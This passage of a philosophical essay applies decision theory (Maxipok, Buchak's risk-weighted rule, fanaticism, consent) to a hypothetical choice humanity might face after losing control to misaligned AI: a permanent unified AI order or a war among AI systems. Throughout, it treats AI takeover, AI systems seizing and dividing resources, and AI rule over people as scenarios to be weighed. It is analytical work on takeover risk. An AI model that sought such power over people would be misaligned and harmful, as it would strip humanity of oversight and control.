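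If the valorium argument is right, it doesn't clearly help the case for conflict. A comfortable life under AI rule would be close to worthless, but so would many recoveries, because people who regained control might never look for the best use of their resources or adopt it. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the value of the future depends mostly on whether there is a thorough process for deciding what to do with it, and on how much of the available resources people then use accordingly. On that view, recovery is valuable mainly because it gives people the chance to hold such a process, and the example's value of 100 would be too high for a recovery in which they never held one.

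The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that value may have an upper bound. This possibility matters for classifying bleak survival mainly because it can move the same future from one cluster to the other. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace, on earth or beyond it, with science advancing and nature restored. Suppose a unified AI order gave people almost all of this but kept the final say over their future. If value rises in proportion to resources, these lives are a tiny fraction of what roughly 10²² reachable star systems could support, and the future belongs in the near-worthless cluster. If value levels off early, the same future may be close to the best possible. Two people who both accept Dichotomy could therefore give opposite advice.

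MacAskill and Assadi's more general objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide the future's resources between them. If some groups use their share very well and others waste theirs, the total value can be any fraction of the maximum. This fits AI Futures Project's later story, in which Consensus-1 leaves people a quarter of the resources in space. If people used their quarter well and the AI systems' share were worth nothing, the future would have about 25% of its possible value, which is neither near-worthless nor near-best.

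Another reader on the forum thought division could have the opposite effect. If there were a vast number of territories, good and bad ones would average out, and most divided futures would be about equally valuable. The priority would then be to avoid extinction before the division. This is plausible if the territories' aims are independent, but a treaty between a few AI systems would create only a few large shares, whose sizes would matter a great deal.

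Even someone who finds Dichotomy plausible should give some weight to views on which it is false. Suppose a reader thinks life under a benign AI order is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30 on the example's scale. Its expected worth is 15, and the unified order leads by 14.25 to 13.5. This assumes that the two moral views can share a scale, and philosophers don't agree on how to build one. But it shows that the unified order can have the higher expected worth even if there is a good chance that life under it is worthless.

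One could also defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by arguing that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe may fade with time, so that only catastrophes affect the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. They count a civilisation of AI systems as human in origin, even if every human has died. Under this rule, human survival has no weight of its own, and the unified order and the conflict world differ only in the chance that AI civilisation is destroyed. MacAskill and Assadi also reject the premise that lesser effects fade, because they think lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

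### Whether severe lock-in is already a catastrophe

In the same forum discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, but can only give good advice more or less often than the alternatives. He thought that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a stronger claim, which Bostrom might never have accepted. He added that showing that better actions exist doesn't give people a reliable way to find them.

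He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most things that could be locked in and make the future predictably worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it could otherwise have been. They would therefore be existential catastrophes, and someone following Maxipok would try to prevent them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

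The world-government case is the paper's closest answer to this, since the lock-in there loses only 5% of the future's value, far from Cotton-Barratt's threshold. But he claims only that most harmful lock-ins are severe, and one hypothetical case can't refute that. How common moderate lock-ins are remains in dispute.

For the AI choice, a 10% line works surprisingly well. If bleak survival is worth 5, it counts as a catastrophe, so Maxipok favours conflict, as expected value does. If it is worth 20, it is acceptable, and both methods favour the unified order. They disagree only when bleak survival is worth between 10 and about 13.7, and Maxipok's mistake in that range is small. At 10, for instance, the unified order has an expected value of 9.8 and conflict has 12.

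Other thresholds for an acceptable outcome do much worse. If losing half of the future's value counts as a catastrophe, Maxipok still favours conflict when bleak survival is worth 40, even though the unified order has the higher expected value, 36.5 against 21. The best threshold is the break-even value, but finding it requires the expected-value calculation that Maxipok was meant to replace.

Another argument for Maxipok in the discussion is that it is easy to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, even if they agree on very little about which values or institutions should become permanent. This is a real advantage when the danger is a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it mostly disappears here, because governments would first have to agree on whether permanent subjection to AI systems is acceptable, and they could disagree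 sharply about that.

The strict version also gives people no reason to seek better terms under a unified order. Raising life there from 5 to about 10.8 on the example's scale, with nothing else changed, would make the unified order as good as conflict. Under strict Maxipok this improvement has no value, since only recovery is acceptable. If bleak survival is classed as a catastrophe, MacAskill and Assadi's two terms also leave the improvement out, because trajectory impact covers only futures that avoid catastrophe. Yet they recognise elsewhere in the paper that the best available action might be to make some very bad futures less bad.

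## Decision theory: what aversion to risk recommends

Many people would refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of extinction or worse, even if they accepted the example's numbers and agreed that conflict had the higher expected value. Decision theorists disagree about whether that refusal can be rational.

### Two reasons to play safe

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At the first, she is sure to see 49 new species. At the second, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

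One possible explanation is that each new species gives Sheila less pleasure than the one before. A hundred species are then worth less than twice as much as fifty, so the safe reserve may give her more pleasure on average even though it gives her fewer species. This kind of caution is consistent with maximizing expected value, because the values already reflect her diminishing pleasure.

The same could be true of the AI choice. Suppose the numbers 100, 5 and −100 measured something like resources, and the value of an outcome grew only with the square root. Recovery would then be worth 10, bleak survival about 2.2 and the worst outcome −10, and the unified order would score higher, 2.08 to 1.57. But someone who reasons this way disagrees about how good the outcomes are, because they think bleak survival is worth 22% as much as recovery, which is above the break-even point of 13.7%. The example's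 values already measure how good each outcome is, so applying the square root to them would count diminishing returns twice.

Pettigrew rules out this explanation by stipulating that every new species gives Sheila the same pleasure. He thinks she could still rationally choose the safe reserve, because it guarantees a good trip. She would then be giving the bad outcome more weight than its probability, which she can't do if she is maximizing expected value.

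### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that many people make but that can't maximize expected value, whatever values they place on the outcomes. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives a simple version. A person first chooses between a certain small benefit and a gamble with a 98% chance of the same small benefit, a 1% chance of a large benefit and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 2% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of the large one, with nothing otherwise.

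Taking the certain benefit in the first choice and the 1% chance of the large benefit in the second is inconsistent with maximizing expected value, however quickly the value of extra benefits falls. The combination is tempting because both options in the second choice will probably give nothing anyway. Let S be the value of the small benefit and L the value of the large one. The first preference requires S to be greater than 0.98S + 0.01L, so 0.02S must be greater than 0.01L. The second requires the opposite, that 0.01L be greater than 0.02S.

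### Buchak's rule

Risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's rule, allows both preferences. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, scaled down according to the chance of getting at least that far. With four outcomes, the score is

v₁ + r(P₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + r(P₄) × (v₄ − v₃).

Here v₁ is the value of the worst outcome and v₄ is the value of the best. P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as v₂, and P₃ and P₄ are defined similarly. The function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk and rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only 25% of the improvement's value to the score, and a 10% chance adds only 1%.

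Suppose the small benefit in the Allais choices is worth 1 and the large one 10. With r(p) = p², the certain benefit scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.981. In the second choice, the 2% chance of the small benefit scores 0.0004 and the 1% chance of the large one scores 0.001. The rule therefore recommends the certain benefit in the first choice and the 1% chance of the large one in the second, the two preferences that expected value could not reconcile.

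In the AI example, the steps run from −100 up to 0, from 0 to 5, and from 5 to 100. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Unified AI order: −100 + (0.999² × 100) + (0.90² × 5) + (0.01² × 95) = −100 + 99.80 + 4.05 + 0.01 = 3.86
- Conflict world: −100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.40² × 5) + (0.10² × 95) = −100 + 98.01 + 0.80 + 0.95 = −0.24

The unified order now leads. Certain extinction scores 0, so this chooser would even prefer a certain end to humanity over a war among AI systems. Rearranging the formula gives the weight that each outcome receives:

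| Outcome | Unified order: probability | Unified order: weight | Conflict: probability | Conflict: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1% | 0.01% | 10% | 1% |
| Bleak survival | 89% | 80.99% | 30% | 15% |
| Extinction | 9.9% | 18.80% | 59% | 82.01% |
| Worse than extinction | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1% | 1.99% |

Conflict scores about 10.7 below its expected value. Of that drop, 9 comes from giving recovery less weight and only about 1 from giving the worst outcome more. Even if nothing worse than extinction could happen in either world, the unified order would score 4.06 to conflict's 1.75.

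### How much caution it takes

A chooser can be more or less cautious than this. If r(p) is p raised to the power k, a higher k means more aversion to risk, and k = 1 gives expected value. A chooser with k below 1 is risk-seeking, as people often are when they are already losing. The second column below shows the certain amount that a chooser with each attitude would consider as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing.

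| k | Worth of an even chance of 100 | Unified order | Conflict world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 14.2 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.35 | 10.5 |
| 1.35 | 39 | 4.39 | 4.35 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 4.21 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.86 | −0.24 |

The ranking changes at a k of about 1.35. A person with that k would swap an even chance of £100 for a certain £39, which seems fairly mild caution. Conflict ranks below certain extinction once k passes about 1.94.

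Caution also changes which disagreements matter. At k = 2, the unified order leads even if bleak survival is worth nothing, scoring −0.19 against conflict's −0.99, because it is less likely to lead to the worst outcome. The chance of recovery that conflict needs to lead rises from 4.85% to about 22%, with the added probability taken from extinction.

Someone averse to risk can still think that people should risk extinction to escape permanent subjection, if the odds are good enough. At k = 2, a 25% chance of recovery with a 75% chance of extinction scores 6.25, while certain bleak survival scores 5. On the example's numbers, though, a war among AI systems doesn't offer good enough odds.

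Maximin is the extreme case of caution. It amounts to setting r(p) to zero for every probability below 1, though Buchak's requirement that r be continuous and always rising strictly excludes this. Both gambles then score −100, so they tie. With any finite k above 1.35, the unified order scores higher. Maximin also ranks certain extinction above both gambles, and would still rank it above the unified order if that order had a 99.9% chance of recovery and a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome. A chooser using Buchak's rule prefers certain extinction to the unified order only when k reaches about 13, where an even chance of 100 is worth about 0.01.

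### The case for sticking to expected value

Many decision theorists think that people who make both Allais choices are making a mistake. Their main argument rests on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should still prefer A after the same chance of a third outcome replaces part of each gamble. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations for this argument in the 1940s. Anyone who obeys the axiom and a few less controversial ones chooses as if maximising expected value on some scale.

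The Allais choices break the axiom. Both options in the first choice include a 98% chance of the small benefit, and both options in the second include a 98% chance of nothing. The decision therefore matters only in the remaining 2%, where one option gives the small benefit for certain and the other gives an even chance of the large benefit or nothing. Because this comparison is the same in both choices, it is hard to see why the person should decide differently in the second.

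The unified order and the conflict world overlap in the same way. Both have at least a 1% chance of recovery, a 30% chance of bleak survival, a 9.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome. These shared chances total 41%. Within the other 59%, the unified order always brings bleak survival, worth 5, while conflict has a 15.3% chance of recovery, an 83.2% chance of extinction and a 1.5% chance of the worst outcome, for an expected value of about 13.7.

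Someone with a k of 1.37 prefers the unified order on the whole table, by 4.36 to 4.11, but prefers conflict when the shared 41% is removed, by 5.52 to 5. They would choose the unified order now and want to switch as soon as they learned that their choice would affect the outcome. In this example, the reversal happens only for a k between about 1.35 and 1.40, but any k other than 1 leads to a similar reversal in some choice. Someone who accepts the axiom must therefore maximize expected value, which on these figures means preferring conflict.

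A defender of Buchak's rule can reply that the shared part matters because it affects how good an outcome the chooser can count on. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain her view, a risk-averse person judges that securing a good worst outcome matters more than securing a good best one. Someone who judges this way assesses the gamble as a whole and has no reason to assess its parts separately. The dispute is then about whether certainty is valuable in itself, and anyone who appeals to the axiom to settle it is already assuming that it isn't.

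In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier draft of his argument, Pettigrew considers another objection, that risk-averse choices can add up to a sure loss. Suppose Sheila must choose between a second pair of reserves the next day. The safe one again offers 49 new species, and the risky one offers 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. Choosing the safe reserve on both days gives her 98 species, but choosing the risky one on both days would give her 100 for certain. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan them together and take the 100. If she doesn't know, her loss doesn't prove that she is irrational, because people who maximise expected value can also end up with a pair of bets that is sure to lose when new evidence changes their beliefs between the two.

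This objection is weak in the AI case, because humanity can't hedge one war with a second that turns out well exactly when the first goes badly. The most practical defence of expected value is also weak here. Someone who faces many independent gambles of similar size will probably do best by maximising expected value each time, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. That reasoning fails if humanity could die out in the first gamble, since there would be no later ones to make up for the loss.

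### Pettigrew's quiet end

Conflict isn't the only prospect that a cautious chooser might rank below extinction. Pettigrew argues that the same could be true of trying to save humanity. His argument is aimed at longtermists, who hold that one of the most important things people can do is to make a long and happy future more likely. He imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life:

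| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: the same numbers of people, mostly in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor has three options: do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

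The fund has by far the highest expected value. Donating to it adds about a billion very happy years of life in expectation, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years. The fund also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, but a long happy one is a hundred times as likely, so the gain far outweighs the loss.

Buchak's rule can reverse this. At k = 1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future is still a hundred times less likely, but it now gets nearly five times the weight. The fund makes both futures more likely, so on this measure it does more harm than good. The rule therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the fund last. On Pettigrew's figures,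 the ranking switches at a k of about 1.4, close to the level of caution at which the result changes in the AI example.

Pettigrew checks whether the result depends on his numbers. For any k of at least 1.5, it holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, and it holds for a wide range of sizes of the donation's effect. It is more sensitive to the value of the best future. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one any worse, a chooser with a k of 1.5 would switch back to the fund. At a k of 1.6, even an eightfold increase wouldn't be enough. The result also weakens if both charities spend some of their money on improving any future in which humanity survives, though at k = 2 it still holds under a strong shift of this kind.

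He doesn't recommend giving money to end humanity. He presents the result as a challenge to longtermists and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with their values or their approach to ethics. In the earlier draft, he hopes the argument fails but says he hasn't found where it does.

Only part of the argument applies to the AI choice. The unified order offers a very likely but modest good, so most people who are averse to risk would still rank it above extinction. The case for conflict, like the case for Pettigrew's fund, depends on a small chance of a large gain, and risk-averse people give such a chance much less weight. Whether anyone should act on chances as small as Pettigrew's is a separate dispute.

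Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that extinction is rarely the best way to prevent a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a mediocre or happy future than to shift it to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making a miserable future more likely, since the realistic ways of doing so include building terrible weapons and rushing the development of advanced AI. They mention AI that takes power from people without killing them.

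A similar reply applies to the AI example. If some precaution turned the conflict world's 1% chance of the worst outcome into an equal chance of extinction, conflict's score at k = 2 would rise from −0.24 to 1.75. A cautious chooser would then prefer an AI war to certain extinction, but not to the unified order.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe an odd result of Buchak's rule. In their example, two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on either planet scores −2, so a cautious chooser would rather its civilisation ended. Humanity, on one of the planets, can die out now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Dying out now scores −2, but waiting scores −15.5. Waiting could stop a gamble that the chooser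 considers unacceptable, yet the rule ranks it below dying out now, because adding a middling outcome lowers the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the rule.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

If reasonable people have different attitudes to risk, someone choosing for all of them has to decide whose attitude to use. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader can't consult the others and must decide whether to go on. If she falls, they all fall. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would go on and three, who are more cautious, would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them.

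Buchak goes further and holds that anyone choosing on someone else's behalf should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless they know the person's own attitude. In the AI example, this principle favours the unified order as long as a k above 1.35 counts as reasonable. Pettigrew thinks the principle is too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious would rule out taking a risk on their behalf. He points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find the danger unacceptable. He would instead take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, with more weight for the cautious. Since experiments suggest that most people dislike risk, he thinks even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose the quiet end.

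How much extra weight the cautious receive can decide the AI case. Suppose half of humanity has a k of 1 and the other, more cautious half has a k of 2. An equal average gives conflict a score of 5.13 and the unified order 4.61. If the cautious half receives more than about 56% of the weight, the unified order leads. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that this extra weight has no principled basis. They mention two more even-handed methods. One is the equal average, and the other ranks one option above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable attitude to risk. The second would leave the unified order and the conflict world unranked.

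They also think the mountain case has a simpler explanation. Most people believe it is wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent, and this would be reason enough for the leader to turn back. The same belief explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, because the patient might well be cautious.

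Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's deeper objection is that a person's attitude to risk may have little to do with what is good for them. If it is only a personal judgment about how to pursue one's goals, other people have little reason to follow it unless they are acting as that person's legal or elected representative. If it does reflect what is good for the person, there is another problem, which they illustrate with Ann and Bob, who both have the Allais preferences. One policy gives Ann the small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of the large one. Another gives Ann the gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit and Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit.

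Both prefer the first policy. But for some probabilities, the two policies are equally likely to produce each pattern of benefits, and differ only in who gets which benefit. An impartial policymaker should apparently be indifferent between them, although everyone affected prefers the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests. They concede that one could instead reject this kind of impartiality and compare each person's prospects rather than the final results.

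### People who don't yet exist

Choices about the long-term future also affect which people will exist (the non-identity problem), and therefore what attitudes to risk people will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and will grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's settled thirties, will certainly have a satisfactory life, and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours having waited, and the risk-loving child's favours having had a child earlier, so the parent turns out to have made the wrong choice either way.

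We could judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen, but this method can require choosing an option that is worse in every case. Suppose a parent can raise a future child in the city or the suburbs. Both homes offer the same gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, except that both outcomes are slightly worse in the city. If the child would love risk if raised in the city but fear it if raised in the suburbs, the method can favour the city, because the city child's attitude makes the gamble look better.

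A similar problem could arise after people lose control to AI systems. Generations under a unified order might grow bored with safety and wish their ancestors had gambled, while the survivors of an AI war might want peace on any terms. Each group would then condemn the choice that produced its attitude to risk. In his earlier draft, Pettigrew replies to a related worry by arguing that if the people in a very good future love risk, they are the lucky ones, and those who suffer in the bad futures have a stronger claim to extra weight. That may be fair, but it doesn't solve the problem when the choice determines people's attitudes.

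The objection doesn't apply to people who are already alive, whose existence no longer depends on the choice. They are also the people an AI war would be most likely to kill. Their attitudes could count even if future people's did not, though most of the value at stake might lie in the distant future.

### Gambling on everyone's behalf

A few people may not have the right to take a gamble on everyone's behalf, even if the gamble is worth taking. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, argues that the company's chief executive had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose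 lives he might be risking.

Häggström accepts that no one can reduce such risks to zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept to let AI development continue. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because advanced AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

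Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. Requiring each person's informed consent, as doctors do, would give everyone a veto, and he observes that hardly any large project could then go ahead. Anything weaker than a veto would no longer be informed consent in the medical sense.

The taxi passengers can wait for the bridge to come down, but once people have lost control to misaligned AI systems, no safe option remains, and vetoing both gambles would leave nothing to choose. Consent still matters for anyone who could change which gamble humanity faces. In the example, a small group that sabotaged a treaty between AI systems would raise everyone's chance of extinction or worse from 10% to 60%. A group that helped negotiate the treaty would lower everyone's chance of recovery from 10% to 1%. Neither group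 would have permission, but the common-sense objection to exposing others to deadly harm counts more heavily against the saboteurs.

People would also have to consent in advance, since an election held after they had lost control might have no effect. Even then, majority rule wouldn't give cautious people the extra weight that Pettigrew wants for them. His climbers would vote five to three to go on. If the riskier course needed approval from three-quarters of voters, the climbers would go back down, and it would be much harder for anyone to claim a mandate for starting a war among AI systems.

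## Decision theory: small chances of a very large gain

Most of conflict's value in the example comes from a 10% chance of recovery. People take and refuse bets at those odds all the time, and they disagree mostly about how cautious to be. But if the chance were one in a million and the prize large enough, anyone who maximises expected value would still have to give up almost any certain good for it. Many philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with maximising expected value.

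The willingness to make such trades is called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any certain good of finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain good.

### Recovery at one in a million

Suppose recovery is impossible under the unified order and has a one-in-a-million chance in the conflict world. The probability taken away from recovery is added to extinction, and the value of recovery, R, is unspecified.

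| Outcome | Value | Unified AI order | Conflict world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | R | 0% | 0.0001% |
| Bleak survival | 5 | 89% | 30% |
| Extinction | 0 | 10.9% | 68.9999% |
| Worse than extinction | −100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Expected value** | | **4.35** | **0.5 + R/1,000,000** |

If recovery is still worth 100, it adds only 0.0001 to conflict's expected value, which stays far below that of the unified order. But conflict has the higher expected value once recovery is worth more than 3.85 million. If recovery is worth ten million, conflict's expected value is 10.5, the same as in the original table. By this measure the two wars are equally good, even though people regain their influence one time in ten in the original war and almost never in this one.

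A value of 3.85 million is 770,000 times that of bleak survival. A ratio that large seems absurd for one planet, but less so for a civilisation that spreads through space. If bleak survival is confined to one star system and value is proportional to the number of lives, people who recovered and settled 770,000 systems would reach that value even if their lives were no better than those under AI rule.

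### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing such bets has drawbacks too. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

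Every swap looked like a good deal, since it multiplied the prize by ten for a tiny loss of probability. But the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas argue that there are only three ways to respond, and they find all of them hard to accept:

- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
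- Refuse a swap somewhere along the way. At that point, no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a minute loss of probability. They call this timidity.
- Agree that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. This makes the rankings inconsistent.

The same steps apply to the AI choice. About 13,800 such swaps lead from guaranteed bleak survival to a one-in-a-million chance of a vast recovery. Someone who would never take the final gamble, whatever the prize, has to either turn down one of those swaps or rank the options in a circle. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour the circular ranking, though they think their paradox gives people some reason to take it more seriously.

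Ordinary risk aversion also doesn't prevent a small chance of a large enough gain from deciding the choice. Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule with k = 2, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so recovery must be worth about 5.3 trillion before conflict ranks higher.

### Wilkinson's case for accepting the bet

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The other funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and it has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

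Wilkinson himself finds this counterintuitive, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

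Wilkinson then argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed 5 to a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If they would still take such a chance over a guaranteed 0.005, then multiplying every value by a thousand turns a bet they accept into one they refuse. That might make sense for money, but he thinks it makes no sense when the numbers already measure moral value.

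If they would not give up even a trifle for the chance, they face a different problem. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trifle at the higher one. A tiny change in the odds would then matter more than any difference in the size of the prize.

One of Wilkinson's arguments uses our uncertainty about ancient Egypt. If what matters is the total value of the world, that total includes how well people's lives went there, which nobody knows exactly. The same unknown amount is therefore part of the total under every option we have today. Wilkinson shows that if the possible values of this unknown are spread widely enough, a gamble with a tiny chance of a big enough prize can have at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching every level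 of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. It is then very hard to deny that the gamble is better, even for someone who would reject it if they knew all about Egypt. If the safe option guarantees a value of 5 and the gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of the prize, a spread of about five million on the same scale is enough.

The argument gets stranger if the unknown is about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much left to discover. Someone who rejects fanaticism may know that they will judge the gamble no better than the safe option, whatever the archaeologists find. But they have to rank the gamble higher until the digging is finished. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

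According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that reasonable people really are this uncertain about the value of the universe, because they don't know how many planets are inhabited. Tarsney thinks the effect applies to many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better. If he is right, a person who rejects fanaticism in principle might still have to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough recovery. They could avoid this by counting only the difference their own choice makes, but Beckstead and Thomas cite work that raises objections to that idea as well.

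Fanaticism also has absurd results. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value must rank it above every result it could produce, and would give up any winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble exists for anyone who is reckless, even if they don't maximise expected value.

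They also argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite good. They imagine a civilisation that is almost certain no infinite gain is possible. It could build an extremely good society, but it would probably spend nearly all its resources looking for an infinite gain until it was certain that none was possible. In choosing between war and unification among AIs, a reckless person would ignore the values in the table and consider only which option gave the better chance of an infinite gain.

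### Putting a ceiling on value

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to suppose that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi give an intuitive reason to believe this with their common-sense utopia, the future of free, peaceful and very happy people described earlier. Going by their common-sense intuitions, they would not trade a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term.

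If someone maximises expected value and counts extinction as zero, this refusal implies that no future can be more than a thousand times as good as the utopia. If that utopia is recovery, which is valued at 100, the best possible future is worth at most 100,000. A one-in-a-million chance of it adds at most 0.1 to conflict's expected value, much less than the 3.85 needed to close the gap. The refusal doesn't prove that value has a limit, because a cautious person might refuse the same bet without believing in one.

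MacAskill and Assadi don't endorse a limit, partly because the value of an act would then depend on remote events. As Beckstead and Thomas put it, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have trivial value if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi add that a limit may not change much in practice. If the universe already contains a vast number of lives, nothing people do can change its total value by much. A curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over such a small range, so a person who believes in a limit would act much like one who doesn't, though with more concern about losses.

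Beckstead and Thomas describe another odd result with two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives ten billion years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If the value of ten billion happy years is already close enough to the limit, the first gamble is better, because avoiding one second of misery is worth more than all the extra years.

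Thinking that value *probably* has a limit may also not be enough. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people treat doubts about moral theories like other doubts, by maximising expected utility, giving any weight to a reckless theory makes them reckless. If the theories are measured on a shared scale, a person who was 99% sure of the limit would need a prize about a hundred times as large, around 385 million, before conflict ranked first in the reworked table. They could avoid recklessness by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but they would then ignore even a theory they thought nearly as likely.

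### The same problem with horrors

Even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there may be no limit to how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. They find it fairly plausible that the same future with ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad.

A person who accepts a ceiling on how good outcomes can be, but no floor on how bad, avoids fanaticism about gains but is still open to fanaticism about losses. In the original table, conflict leads by 5.15. Suppose an AI war also has a one-in-a-million chance of a horror worth −5.15 million, and the chance of extinction is lower by the same amount. This reduces conflict's expected value by 5.15, which cancels its lead. The horror is 51,500 times as bad as the example's worst outcome, as if suffering filled 51,500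 star systems instead of one.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that if the common-sense utopia has close to the maximum possible value, humanity's survival is bad in expectation whenever there is more than a one-in-10²² chance that someone will use all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems to produce as much suffering as possible. They consider this a serious problem for the view that a good future is easy to reach because value levels off early.

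The same horror might also happen under the unified order, so a tiny chance of it doesn't necessarily favour that order. If the chance is one in a million in both worlds, it makes no difference to the choice. If it is one in a million under conflict but two in a million under the unified order, conflict's lead doubles to 10.3. The effect on the choice depends on the difference between two very small probabilities, which is even harder to know than either of them.

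### Ignoring very small chances

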